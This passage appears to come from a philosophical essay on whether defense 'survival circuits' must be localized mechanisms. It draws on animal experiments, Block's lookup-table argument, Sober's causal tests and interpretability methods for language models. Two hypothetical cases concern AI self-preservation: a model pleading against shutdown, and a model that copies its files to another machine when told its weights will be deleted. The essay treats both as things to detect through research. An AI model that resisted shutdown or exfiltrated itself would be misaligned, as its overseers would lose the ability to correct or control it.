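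The robot's responses are only superficially coordinated. It freezes, stops eating and raises its simulated heart rate together because the programmers wrote all three into the same line. If someone altered that line so that the robot carried on eating, it would still stop eating after every other history. In Kunwar's mice, by contrast, killing one type of cell changed the responses to several kinds of threat. The robot and the real rat respond identically to sensory input but very differently to changes made inside them. A definition that considers only inputs and outputs cannot capture that difference.

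Several objections to Block's example also apply to the robot. One is that nobody could build the table. Block roughly estimates that there are 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Even if the robot had only one sensor, which registered light or dark once a second, it could have 2^3600 different histories in an hour, which is more than 10^1083. Block answers that a claim about what a concept means must also hold in cases that are merely possible. This is a fair answer to someone who *defines* a defense circuit by its inputs and outputs. But a researcher who finds rich, flexible defensive behavior in a real system can safely rule out a complete table.

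Hanoch Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the linguistic behavior of Block's machine, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If he is right, the machine is not an example of something that behaves the right way but has the wrong inner processes. To make a similar reply about the robot, we would have to find a difference in its behavior, and by design there is none during the hour the table covers.

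A more serious worry is that a survival circuit does not need to be intelligent. It might need no more intelligence than a toaster has, so Block's verdict does not carry over automatically. The table also has a memory and a search procedure, so it would meet a requirement for "some mechanism". The robot fails to qualify for a different reason. Its memory and search procedure are the same whether it is fleeing or eating. Only the entries differ, and they are unrelated to one another. Nothing in the robot detects threats in general or coordinates the responses to them.

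### A thermostat and a pleading language model

Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* discusses the complaint that behaviorism is too liberal because it grants mental properties to things that lack them. A thermostat, which turns on the heating when a room gets too cold, does not support a similar complaint against the dispositional reading, because the thermostat's behavior alone is enough to rule it out as a survival circuit. A cold room is no threat to the thermostat, which protects the people in the room, and a single trigger and response cannot form a coherent pattern. The thermostat is at least as awkward for the localized reading, since it has an identifiable, dedicated pathway from detection to response, and such a pathway is clearly not sufficient for a survival circuit.

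A computer that protects itself from overheating is closer to a borderline case. As its processor gets hotter, it speeds up the fan, slows down its other work and finally shuts down. Overheating is a real danger to the machine, and one temperature reading controls several responses, including the suppression of competing activity. We might call this system a crude counterpart of the circuits that regulate an animal's temperature. It is not a general defense circuit, because it does not respond to water, power surges or theft.

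Suppose a language model has been trained on many stories in which a machine begs not to be switched off. A user types that he is about to shut the model down, and it produces a moving plea. The plea doesn't show that the model detected a threat to itself, because it may only have recognized a familiar kind of scene. It might plead just as readily on behalf of a fictional robot. It might also fail to respond to a real threat that looks nothing like the stories, such as a system log entry showing that its weights are scheduled for deletion.

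The plea may not belong to any wider pattern either. If the user next asks for the command that shuts the model down, and the model supplies it, the plea was an isolated response. Block describes a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His games are brilliant, but only because his opponents are. The model's plea could similarly reproduce the fears that human writers gave to their characters.

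However, the plea's origin in training text does not settle the matter. A rat learns from experience to fear a tone, and the fear still belongs to the rat. Block himself accepts that a machine could be intelligent in its own right even though people made it so. From the same stories, a network might have learned to recognize many kinds of threat to its operation and to respond to them in connected ways. A single plea would look the same whether the network had learned this or was only repeating the text. In a text in the course *24.09x Minds and Machines*, Block argues similarly that the same bodily motions can be a throw or a dance to shake off ants, depending on what caused them.

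There are too many possible conversations for a language model to store a separate reply to each one, so it has to use the same weights for many different inputs. Every capable language model therefore has more internal organization than Block's machine. But that organization may be for grammar or the conventions of storytelling, and none of it has to involve threats to the model.

### The version that survives

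The dispositional reading is defensible if it drops the claim that only behavior matters. The revised reading says that a system has a defense circuit if it is disposed to meet a range of threats to itself with coordinated responses, and if some organization inside the system produces those responses. The organization has to be shared across threats and responses, so that altering it would change many of them in related ways. This excludes the robot with the table and any system whose defenses depend wholly on a person working it by remote control. In the remote-control case, the source of the responses is outside the system, just as a mine under the floor is outside a steel cup and does not make the cup fragile.

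The revised version allows the organization to lie anywhere. It could be a chain of dedicated cells, a direction in the activity of ten units, or a pattern across a whole network whose parts also do other work. A defender of localization can fairly point out that this still requires a mechanism, at least in Machamer and colleagues' broad sense of the word. But the revised version no longer requires the mechanism to be compact or dedicated.

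Some cases are still borderline. A robot might have one stored routine for cats, another for hawks and a third for snakes, each controlling several responses. It would be better organized than the lookup table, but it could not defend itself against a new kind of predator. The more its routines have in common, the stronger the case that it has a single defense circuit.

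## One internal state behind many defensive responses

A robot with separate routines for cats, hawks and snakes might do better if all three predators switched on the same inner condition. That condition could make it freeze, stop it from eating and prepare it to run. The robot would then have a *common internal state*, meaning one that several triggers can switch on and that drives several responses.

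Requiring a single internal state behind many defensive responses is an intermediate position between requiring a localizable mechanism and accepting a distributed disposition. On this view, a survival circuit must do more than produce reliable behavior, but it doesn't need a dedicated pathway, because the state could be the activity of one cluster of cells or a pattern across many units that also do other work.

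### Nine links or six

The psychologist Neal Miller used thirst to argue for shared states. A rat becomes thirsty if it goes without water, eats dry food or receives an injection of salt solution. It then drinks more, presses a lever more often for water, and tolerates more bitter quinine in the water. Miller pointed out in *Liberalization of Basic S-R Concepts* (1959) that connecting each of the three causes directly to each of the three effects takes nine links. Six are enough if all three causes act on a single state of thirst that produces all three effects.

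The same count applies to defense. The odor of a cat, a shadow overhead and a tone that predicts a shock might each make a rat freeze, slow its heart and interrupt its feeding. Connecting *m* triggers to *n* responses takes *m* × *n* direct links, or *m* + *n* links through a shared state. Ten triggers and ten responses would need 100 direct links but only 20 through a shared state. With two of each, the shared state saves no links, and with one trigger and three responses it adds one. The argument therefore supports a shared state only when both the threats and the responses are varied.

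The shared state also limits which patterns of response are possible. Suppose it varies only in strength and a stronger state makes every response more likely. If cat odor causes more freezing than the tone does, it must also slow the heart more often. Nine separate links would allow any combination. An experimenter could therefore refute the six-link model by finding threats that rank differently for different responses.

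Psychologists had already argued about what such a state is. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) distinguished two ideas that their colleagues often confused. An "intervening variable" only summarizes a relation between things an experimenter can observe, while a "hypothetical construct" refers to something that exists inside the animal. "Thirst" could be a convenient term in an equation or a real condition of the brain. A survival circuit has to be real in the second sense because it controls the animal's responses, so the fact that including one simplifies a diagram is not enough to show that it exists.

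### When simplicity counts as evidence

The philosopher Elliott Sober (1998), in *Black Box Inference*, proposed an empirical procedure for deciding between the two diagrams, one with an intervening variable and one without. He does not think simplicity alone settles the matter.

Sober's *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* explains one way simplicity can matter. A model usually has parameters, which are numbers that researchers adjust to fit their data, such as the strength of each link. A model with more parameters can fit the data more closely, but some of what it fits will be chance variation. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed how to correct for this with a criterion that takes the logarithm of the probability the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data, then subtracts the number of parameters.

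Suppose each link in Miller's diagrams adds one adjustable number. The nine-link model's penalty is then three points larger than the six-link model's. To score better, the nine-link model must make the data more than about 20 times as probable as the six-link model does, because a difference of three in the natural logarithm corresponds to a factor of *e*³.

The model with a shared state could score best even if no such state exists. Akaike's criterion estimates how well a model will predict new data, and Sober points out that a false model can sometimes be expected to predict better than a true one. Clatterbuck, in *Using causal models to think about mindreading*, likewise concludes that model selection shows the advantages of intervening variables but provides no way to test for them.

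A more direct test is possible when the two structures predict different observations. Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, notes that data on two responses to the same trigger can sometimes show whether an intermediate state connects the trigger to the responses, which data on one trigger and one response cannot do.

### Freezing and a slower heart

In a hypothetical experiment, a rat faces the same threat, at the same strength, in many trials. In half of the trials, a defensive state switches on. When it is on, the rat freezes with probability 0.9 and its heart slows with probability 0.9. When it is off, each response has a probability of 0.1. Nothing else connects the two responses.

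The rat freezes in half of all trials, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and its heart slows equally often. When the state is on, both responses occur with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. When it is off, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The average is 0.41, so both responses occur in 41 percent of trials. If the threat acted on each response through a separate link, and each still occurred half the time, both would occur in only 25 percent.

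| Outcome of a trial | Shared state | Separate links |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing and slower heart | 41% | 25% |
| Freezing only | 9% | 25% |
| Slower heart only | 9% | 25% |
| Neither | 41% | 25% |

An experimenter who recorded only freezing would see it in half the trials under either hypothesis. Recording both responses makes even a short experiment informative. Sober uses the law of likelihood, under which evidence favors whichever hypothesis makes it more probable. Suppose that in ten trials the responses agree eight times (both occur or neither does) and disagree twice. That result is about seven times as probable if the responses share an internal state as it is if they have separate links. If they agree only five times, the result is about 14 times as probable with separate links.

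The experimenter has to keep the threat the same. Suppose there is no shared state, but half the trials contain cat odor. If the odor raises the probability of each response from 0.1 to 0.9 through separate links, the two will again coincide in 41 percent of trials, but because of the odor. Among the trials with odor, they coincide 81 percent of the time, as expected by chance for two independent responses that each occur 90 percent of the time.

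The test also requires the state to vary while the threat stays the same. If the odor switched the state on every time, the responses would coincide in 81 percent of trials with or without a shared state, so the test couldn't be used to detect one.

Two responses that share an underlying state can even occur together less often than they would by chance. A rat cannot freeze and flee at the same moment. Suppose the state is on in half of trials. When it is on, the rat freezes in 45 percent of trials and flees in another 45 percent; when it is off, each figure is 5 percent. Overall, the rat freezes in a quarter of trials and flees in a quarter. If the two responses were independent, they would occur together in about 6 percent of trials, but they never do. An experimenter who expected every shared cause to produce a positive correlation would wrongly reject this one. The test works better with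 bodily changes that can accompany either action, such as the release of a stress hormone.

### Other causes of the same correlation

Sober developed his test partly for a dispute about whether chimpanzees think about what others see and hear. In one experiment, chimpanzees mostly chose to steal food through an opaque tunnel rather than a transparent one. In another, they mostly chose a quiet trapdoor over a noisy one. Sober proposed combining the two tasks. Success in one should predict success in the other if a chimpanzee thinks about what its competitor will notice, but not if it has learned two unrelated rules.

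Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, objects that a chimpanzee could connect the tasks without thinking about minds. It might have learned to avoid being *detected*, in the sense that litmus paper detects acid. Success in the two tasks would then be just as strongly correlated. Her objection also applies to survival circuits, because a correlation between two responses can show that they share a cause without showing that the cause is a defensive state.

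Drowsiness could be the shared cause in the rat. Suppose that the threat affects freezing and the heart through separate links, and that both links work well when the rat is alert and badly when it is drowsy. If the rat is alert in half the trials, and each response has the same probabilities of 0.9 when it is alert and 0.1 when it is drowsy, both responses will occur in 41 percent of trials. Yet drowsiness would also make the rat slower to find food, and nobody would call alertness a defense circuit. Statisticians might call this variation in alertness shared noise. Alternatively, one response could cause the other, if the slower heart makes the rat freeze. Sober writes more generally that a theory of causation needs safeguards against mistaking an event that merely accompanies an effect for its cause.

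Interventions can separate these explanations. Suppose an experimenter has found cells that are active in exactly the trials where the proposed state seems to be on. The experimenter presents the usual threat and either switches these cells on in every trial or gives the rat a drug that keeps its heart from slowing. The table shows how often the rat should then freeze.

| What explains the correlation | Cells switched on | Heart kept from slowing |
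|---|---|---|
| The cells carry a shared defensive state | 90% | 50% |
| The rat is sometimes drowsy, and the cells only reflect this | 50% | 50% |
| The slower heart causes freezing, and the cells only reflect it | 50% | 18% |

The 18 percent comes from the original trials, in which the rat froze in 9 of every 50 cases where its heart did not slow. All three explanations predict the same correlation before anyone intervenes, but they predict different results afterwards.

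In *Intervention and Experiment*, Mikhalevich disputes the common view that researchers can uncover causal structure only by intervening. The rat example partly supports her, because an experimenter who measured drowsiness could limit the comparison to trials in which the rat was equally alert, and the correlation would disappear if drowsiness had caused it. But this works only for causes that the experimenter has thought of and can measure. Switching the cells on doesn't require a complete list of alternative causes, though the intervention must not affect anything else that matters.

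It also weakens Andrews's objection without removing it. Cells that produce both responses when activated might signal general arousal, which also rises when an animal meets a mate. To find out, the experimenter would have to test whether food and mates also activate the cells, and whether the cells then drive feeding and courtship. Kunwar's stimulation of the hypothalamus in mice produced several defensive responses and interrupted feeding and mating, as expected of a defensive state but not of general arousal.

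### Whether a distributed network can be in one state

Nothing so far requires the shared state to be in one place. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), writing about beliefs in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, gave a reason to doubt that a distributed network could contain such a state. People ordinarily assume that beliefs are *functionally discrete*, meaning that a person can gain or lose one without the others, and that one can cause an action while another plays no part.

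In one example, a woman called Alice has two reasons to go to her office. She wants to send some email and to speak to her research assistant. Either would be enough, but people assume that there is still a fact about which one made her go, and that it might have been only the email.

Ramsey and colleagues then described a small artificial network with 16 input units, four in the middle and one output. They trained it to judge whether 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", were true. Each weight contributed to the network's judgments about many statements, so no unit or weight stored any one of them. A second network, trained on the same statements plus one more, had different weights throughout. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask which stored statement caused a given output. They argued that if human memory works this way, beliefs as people ordinarily understand them do not exist.

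One could similarly argue against distributed survival circuits that all of a network's weights, including those that matter for feeding, help produce its response to a predator. The network would then have no defensive state distinct from its state as a whole.

Ramsey and colleagues' argument is weaker for defensive states than for beliefs. A belief lasts even when its holder isn't thinking about it, so they had reason to look for it in the weights rather than in a passing pattern of activation. A defensive state is supposed to come and go, so it can be a pattern of activation that a threat switches on, even if the weights that make this possible also serve other purposes. The argument applies more directly to the survival circuit, which has to exist even while the animal is safe.

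Andy Clark replied in *Connectionist Minds* (1990) that Ramsey and colleagues had looked for discrete states at the wrong level of description. He relied mainly on cluster analysis, in which a researcher records the activations of the middle units for many inputs, then groups the inputs that produce similar patterns. In NETtalk, a network that learned to turn written English into speech sounds, the patterns fell into two large groups, one for vowels and one for consonants. Versions of the network trained from different random starting weights ended with different weights but nearly the same groups. Two networks can therefore share an organization that can't be seen in a list of their weights.

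Clustering shows that a researcher can tell the patterns apart, but not that the rest of the network responds to them differently. Vowels might produce similar activations just because their inputs are similar. Clark's reply therefore needs evidence from interventions, just as the correlation between freezing and heart rate does.

In *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel (1994) took Ramsey and colleagues to assume that whenever the units and connections that encode one representation are causally active, every other representation encoded in them must be active too. They gave a specific network as a counterexample.

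Network B shows how the assumption can fail. All ten of its units are active both under threat and when food is present, yet removing one direction stops freezing and leaves feeding intact. The network can therefore be in the threat state without being in the food state. Researchers have looked for such directions in language models, including directions for emotions.

The reply shows only that a distributed network *can* have functionally discrete states. Ramsey and colleagues would be right about a network whose patterns for threat and food overlapped heavily. Functional discreteness therefore has to be tested in each network, because distributed information neither guarantees it nor rules it out.

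### The marks of a central state

An observer who cannot yet intervene may still find signs of a shared state in behavior. In *A Framework for Studying Emotions across Species*, Anderson and Adolphs (2014) propose that an emotion is a central state of the brain that causes behavior, bodily changes and changes in thinking in parallel. David Anderson's laboratory also carried out Kunwar's experiment. The framework lists several properties that such states have and simple reflexes usually lack:

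- *Persistence*: the state outlasts its trigger.
- *Scaling*: a stronger or repeated trigger produces a stronger state, which may change one response into another.
- *Valence*: the state is broadly positive or negative, so the animal seeks or avoids what causes it.
- *Generalization*: different triggers can produce the state, and once it is on, it affects behavior in other situations.

In *Behavioral Responses to a Repetitive Visual Threat Stimulus Express a Persistent State of Defensive Arousal in Drosophila*, Gibson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015) looked for these marks of an internal state in fruit flies. They repeatedly passed a shadow over flies in an enclosed arena. This made the flies walk faster and hop more, and the effect outlasted the shadows. Feeding flies scattered, and they stayed away from the food longer when more shadows had passed.

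The team modeled the state as a *leaky integrator*, which works like a bucket with a hole in it. Suppose each shadow adds one unit, half the contents drain away in the interval between shadows, and the fly avoids food while the level is above 0.5. After one shadow, the level is 1 and takes one interval to drain to 0.5. After three shadows, it is 1.75 and takes almost two intervals. A single quantity can therefore account for both scaling and persistence.

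Two separate quantities could also explain why both responses persist and scale, since hopping and staying away from food might each have its own leaky integrator. The case for one state is stronger if the two responses fade together from trial to trial, so that a fly that stops hopping early also returns to the food early. This applies Sober's test to the timing of the responses rather than to their presence or absence.

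None of these marks depends on where the state is. In Scientific American's *On the Nature of Fear*, Adolphs calls fear a latent variable, meaning an unobserved cause that explains what an observer can see. He expects its neural details to be very different in an octopus and a rat. But he treats similar properties in the activity of the mouse hypothalamus as early evidence that this region helps make up the state itself rather than only passing it on to the muscles.

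The marks are not sufficient for a defense circuit. Hunger also persists, scales and generalizes, so something else must make a state defensive. The marks don't guarantee a shared state either, since the robot with the lookup table would show all of them until its table ran out of entries.

### Motive states and basic emotions

Scarantino adds the missing reference to function. In his theory, a state is basic fear because it evolved to deal with danger. He says his account and LeDoux's agree on much of how this works. Both describe a mechanism that automatically generates a "global motive state", which consists of changes in the body and in brain arousal. General-purpose cognitive systems then fit the animal's actions to its circumstances. A rat may freeze automatically and later take a learned route out of the chamber, with the same state influencing both responses.

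They disagree about how much this state causes. Scarantino describes LeDoux as more tentative about whether the state itself causes behavior. This matters for the intermediate position because, if the circuit triggers freezing directly and bodily arousal is only another result, the global state is one more effect of the threat. The common cause would then be the circuit's earlier activity. Switching on the arousal alone would show which description is right.

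Scarantino also thinks it would be "too hasty" to call survival circuits basic emotions under another name. He wants a theory of emotion to explain how emotions motivate behavior, while LeDoux wants it to explain how feelings arise.

Scarantino's version of the shared state is looser than the one in older theories. The psychologist Paul Ekman thought that an emotion sets off a mandatory cascade of facial expressions, bodily changes and actions. If so, these responses should be highly correlated and specific to each emotion, but Scarantino accepts that decades of research have not found this. Some critics concluded that emotions emerge from the responses rather than causing them. On their view, "fear" would name the combination of responses. The separate-links model similarly has no state between the threat and the responses.

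Scarantino keeps the hidden cause but makes its effects probabilistic. Basic fear prioritizes the general aim of avoiding danger, and learning influences both what triggers it and what the animal does. This flexibility makes evolutionary sense, since an animal that always responded the same way would often choose badly. But it also makes the theory harder to refute, because weak correlations between responses no longer count against a shared state that may produce flight on one occasion and hiding on the next. In the Scientific American discussion, Barrett goes further and says that people sometimes laugh or fall asleep when threatened. A theory that allows for all these responses cannot rest on correlations between them, and needs interventions on the state to give it testable content.

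It is also unclear how many threats one state has to cover. In the same discussion, Michael Fanselow points out that cues for pain, natural predators and the odor of frightened companions all activate overlapping circuits in rodents and produce common responses, such as freezing and reduced sensitivity to pain. Adolphs expects science to find perhaps a dozen kinds of fear that depend on different neural systems. It is therefore reasonable to require that one state cover several threats, but not every threat.

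## How to test for a defensive mechanism in a trained network

A trained network is easier to experiment on than a brain because researchers can read every activation at once, change any of them and repeat the same run exactly. The difficulty is that a network has an enormous number of parts and most of them have no obvious meaning, as *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out.

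### Two meanings of "circuit"

Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of networks, use the word "circuit" in their own sense. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) treats a network as a graph, with units as nodes and connections as edges. A circuit is a subgraph, or selection of these nodes and edges, that contains at least one path from an input to an output. Researchers judge a proposed circuit by how well it reproduces some behavior of the full network.

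LeDoux's circuits have a function that benefits the animal, such as defense or feeding. A circuit in the interpretability sense can perform any function, including processing grammar, and it need not be small or dedicated to one function. Because the whole network is a subgraph of itself, every behavior has a circuit in this sense. It is more informative to ask how small that circuit can be and what else its parts do.

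The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and give every possible next token a score called a *logit*. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 *attention heads*, which carry information from one position in the text to another. All the model's components read from and add to a shared running total, the *residual stream*. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced this ability to a small set of heads, which form a circuit for choosing a name, not a survival circuit. Three of these heads are mainly responsible for writing the correct name to the output.

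### A search, step by step

Suppose a language model manages a company's computers, and researchers want to know whether it has a defense circuit. They begin with pairs of messages that differ as little as possible. One says an administrator will delete the model's weights at six o'clock, and the other says the same about some old log files. The researchers also need messages about the deletion of a different model, or of a character in a story, because the network might respond to any talk of deletion. For each message they measure a response, such as the probability that the model copies its files to another machine. If a threat doesn't raise that probability, there is no defensive behavior to explain. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, recommends writing down in advance which results would count as success or failure.

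The researchers then look for activations that track whether the message was threatening. They can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts this from the activations alone. An even simpler method is to average the activations for each kind of message and subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction. They can also train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of many *features*, only a few of which are active at a time, and look for features that are active mainly under threat.

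All of these methods find information that the network contains but may not use. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from its presence. A model that reads about deletion will probably represent deletion whether or not it responds defensively. Munigety found fifteen features in GPT-2 small that were much more active for one name than for others. Ablating one of them lowered the model's preference for the correct name by about 0.7 logits, from an average of 3.73. Ablating all fifteen still left the model correct on 98 percent of prompts. The most selective features also tended to have the weakest effects. This was a small experiment by one researcher on an old model, but it shows that selectivity can be a misleading guide to a feature's effect on the output.

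In the deletion example, the researchers next ablate the direction they found and see whether the model stops copying its files. They then use *activation patching*, inserting an internal value from one run into another. If they insert the direction's value from a threatening run into a harmless one, the model should start copying its files. Munigety patched single heads between sentences that differed only in their names. Patching the output of one head shifted the model's preference by slightly more than the full difference in preference between the two sentences. Finally, the researchers can *steer* the model by adding the direction to its activations at a chosen strength.

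Passing these tests would show only that the direction affects one response to one threat. A defense circuit has to do more, so the same direction should also respond to other threats, such as a log entry scheduling the model's replacement. Ablating it should weaken other defensive responses, such as the model dropping its current work to look for information about the shutdown. The model should still be able to write code after the ablation. If it can't, the defensive responses may have weakened simply because the ablation damaged the model.

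Repeating only the probe on the new threats is not enough. When Munigety changed the wording of the prompts, the important head kept nearly all of its effect, but the features' effects weakened substantially, even where the features stayed active for the same names. A threat feature might likewise respond to a new threat without influencing what the model does about it.

### Testing with natural values

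Steering can also mislead, because a strong push along a direction may drive activations to values that no ordinary input produces and change the behavior through parts of the network that are not normally involved in it.

Che and Li (2026) avoid this in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* by setting a feature only to values it takes on natural inputs. Their tests compare an input that produces a behavior with a matched input that does not. For a search like the one above, let *c*₁ be the threatening message and *c*₀ the harmless one, and let *z*₁ and *z*₀ be the feature's natural values on them. Let *Y*(*c*, *z*) be the average strength of the behavior on input *c* when the experimenter sets the feature to *z*. The natural contrast is the ordinary difference in behavior between the two messages, *Y*(*c*₁, *z*₁) − *Y*(*c*₀, *z*₀).

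*Installation* puts the threat value into the harmless run and measures how much of the contrast appears:

installation = [*Y*(*c*₀, *z*₁) − *Y*(*c*₀, *z*₀)] / [*Y*(*c*₁, *z*₁) − *Y*(*c*₀, *z*₀)]

*Removal* puts the harmless value into the threatening run and measures how much of the contrast disappears:

removal = [*Y*(*c*₁, *z*₁) − *Y*(*c*₁, *z*₀)] / [*Y*(*c*₁, *z*₁) − *Y*(*c*₀, *z*₀)]

*Downstream rescue* begins with a change earlier in the network that weakens both the feature and the behavior. The experimenter leaves that change in place and restores the feature to *z*₁. If *Y*ᵤ is the behavior after the earlier change and *Y*ᵣ is the behavior after the restoration, then:

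rescue = [*Y*ᵣ − *Y*ᵤ] / [*Y*(*c*₁, *z*₁) − *Y*ᵤ]

The rescue score is a fraction of the damage that the earlier change did, and that damage may be smaller than the natural contrast. Che and Li use installation to measure whether the feature is sufficient for the behavior, and the larger of removal and rescue to measure whether the model uses the feature.

Che and Li tested subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. After "The nurse" the model should prefer "is" to "are", and after "The nurses" it should prefer "are". Its preference for the singular verb averaged 4.10 logits after singular nouns and −3.21 after plural ones, a contrast of about 7.32. They tested 147 features, spread over six points in the model, on nouns that had played no part in selecting the features. Giving the features their singular-noun values after plural nouns raised the preference to 3.71, a shift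 of 95 percent of the contrast. Removing the features also accounted for 95 percent of the contrast. The earlier change lowered the preference after singular nouns from 4.10 to 2.89, and restoring the features brought it back to 3.95, a rescue of 88 percent. The rescue is less impressive than it looks, because the earlier change had removed only about a sixth of the contrast.

Che and Li also tested a feature in Gemma 2 2B, a larger model, that is active when a question concerns a person, film, song or city unfamiliar to the model. Ferrando and colleagues had shown in 2025 that steering with this feature makes the model decline to answer. Che and Li confirmed this on 400 questions about unfamiliar subjects, where steering raised the share that the model declined to answer from 33 to 79 percent.

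At natural values, this effect almost disappeared. Setting the feature near the top of its usual range at one token raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Setting it at the same token to a value far above any it had reached naturally raised the share by 12 points. Much of the original 46-point effect therefore seems to come from steering at several tokens, but even at one token the unnatural value had a much larger effect than the natural one. In the paired tests, installation transferred 12 percent of the contrast and removal eliminated 7 percent. With only 148 pairs, neither figure differs reliably from zero, and the figure for installation could be as high as 34 percent.

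Che and Li also tested directions, which they found by subtracting averages, for familiar and unfamiliar subjects in Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

| What Che and Li tested | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 grammar features | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| "Unknown" feature in Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not tested |
| Direction in Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Direction in Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

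The results also depend on how the experimenter writes a value into the model. With a second method, which matched the requested values of the grammar features more exactly, installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56. This is probably because later layers take the whole residual stream as input, and the two methods change it differently.

### What localized, redundant and distributed mechanisms would show

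We can apply the tests to the small networks A, B and C, using the freezing readout to measure behavior. Suppose the backup in C switches on when a threat signal arrives and the main unit is silent. The earlier change in the rescue test erases the threat signal before it reaches any unit.

| Part tested | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single unit in A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of the ten units in B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
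| All ten units in B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The main unit in C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The backup in C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both units in C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing C's main unit has no effect because the threat signal still switches on the backup. When the experimenter erases the signal instead, both units stay inactive and the readout falls to zero. Restoring the main unit's activity then brings the freezing back. Large effects from installation and rescue, with little effect from removal, are therefore a sign of redundancy.

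In B, each unit has a small score and the whole group has a high one. The small scores show up only in the readout, not in whether the animal freezes, so searching for a distributed mechanism requires a graded measure.

When several parts are all necessary, the pattern is the opposite of C's. If an animal froze only when two units were both active, removing either unit would abolish freezing, but installing or restoring only one would not produce it.

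The direction in Gemma looks somewhat like this, with a higher score for removal than for installation or rescue. The direction in Llama resembles C because its installation score is high and its removal score is low, but under C the rescue score should also be high, and it is only 0.26. Che and Li suggest that later parts of the models may compensate for the changes, which would make the removal and rescue scores lower than they should be.

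The grammar features score highly on all three tests, as do the single unit in A and the complete set in B, so high scores alone can't distinguish these cases. The experimenter has to test smaller groups to see whether a few features cause most of the effect. The mechanism is localizable in the sense that it consists of a limited set of 147 features, but it is not in one place in the model.

### Compensation after ablation

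McGrath and colleagues showed that later layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters can compensate when an earlier layer is disrupted. They gave the model 1,209 prompts about facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts. A later attention layer often increased its own contribution to the right answer, and some late layers that normally reduce the model's confidence in its answer reduced it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70 percent of the lost support for the answer. They warned that a weak effect from ablating a part does not show that the part is unimportant.

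Rats without a basolateral amygdala can learn to fear a place, but they need extra training. The language model compensated within a single run, with no change to its weights. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this "self-repair" in models of several sizes and families, although it was usually incomplete.

GPT-2 small is a real counterpart to network C. Gong and colleagues report that ablating its three main name heads lowers the preference for the right name by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Yet in Munigety's experiment, copying just one of the main heads into another run changed the model's preference. Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring individual parts of an intact network may not distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part, as with the three zeros for C's backup.

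The researchers measured the effect of ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and looked for heads whose effect grew. This method ranked a known backup above another head about 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the method did no better than chance at finding the same backups. The method requires the experimenter to already know the main heads.

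In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) doubt that the backups were dormant. They think most compensation comes from *counterweights*, parts that oppose the main signal all the time. Suppose a main unit adds 1 to a freezing readout and a counterweight subtracts 0.4 whenever the main unit is active, so the readout under threat is 0.6. Ablating the main unit also silences the counterweight, so the readout falls by only 0.6, even though the unit had been contributing 1 and nothing has switched on to replace it.

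An experimenter can tell these possibilities apart by turning the main signal down in steps. A counterweight should weaken in proportion, while a backup like C's should stay off until the signal is weak enough. Ahmad and colleagues did this in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In 68 of the 81 parts they tested, the effect changed roughly linearly with the strength of the main signal. Of these 68, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. The researchers had chosen parts whose outputs affect words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

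If they are right, a weak ablation effect is not enough to establish redundancy. But a component that opposes a behavior cannot produce it just by ceasing to oppose it, so when nearly all of the behavior survives, as in GPT-2 small, something else must still be producing it.

The same experiments give the localist view some support. In each of the four models, one or two units accounted for more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. Large networks can therefore concentrate much of a behavior in very few parts, though not necessarily all of it.

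### Several circuits for one behavior

Even without compensation, a search may find too many circuits. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It had two middle layers with three units each, so they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that each performed the task perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit also had hundreds of possible interpretations, which assign simple logical steps to its units.

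Larger networks made the problem worse. When the researchers increased the size of the middle layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

If 85 pathways are each enough to produce the behavior, anyone who holds that a survival circuit must be *the* pathway from threat to response needs some reason to choose one. The difficulty is smaller than the count suggests, since two circuits count separately even if they differ by one connection. A circuit that works in isolation also may not be the one the intact network relies on. Interventions should rule out some candidates, but they do not solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues also compared the network with two possible algorithms by changing its internal values, and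 found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

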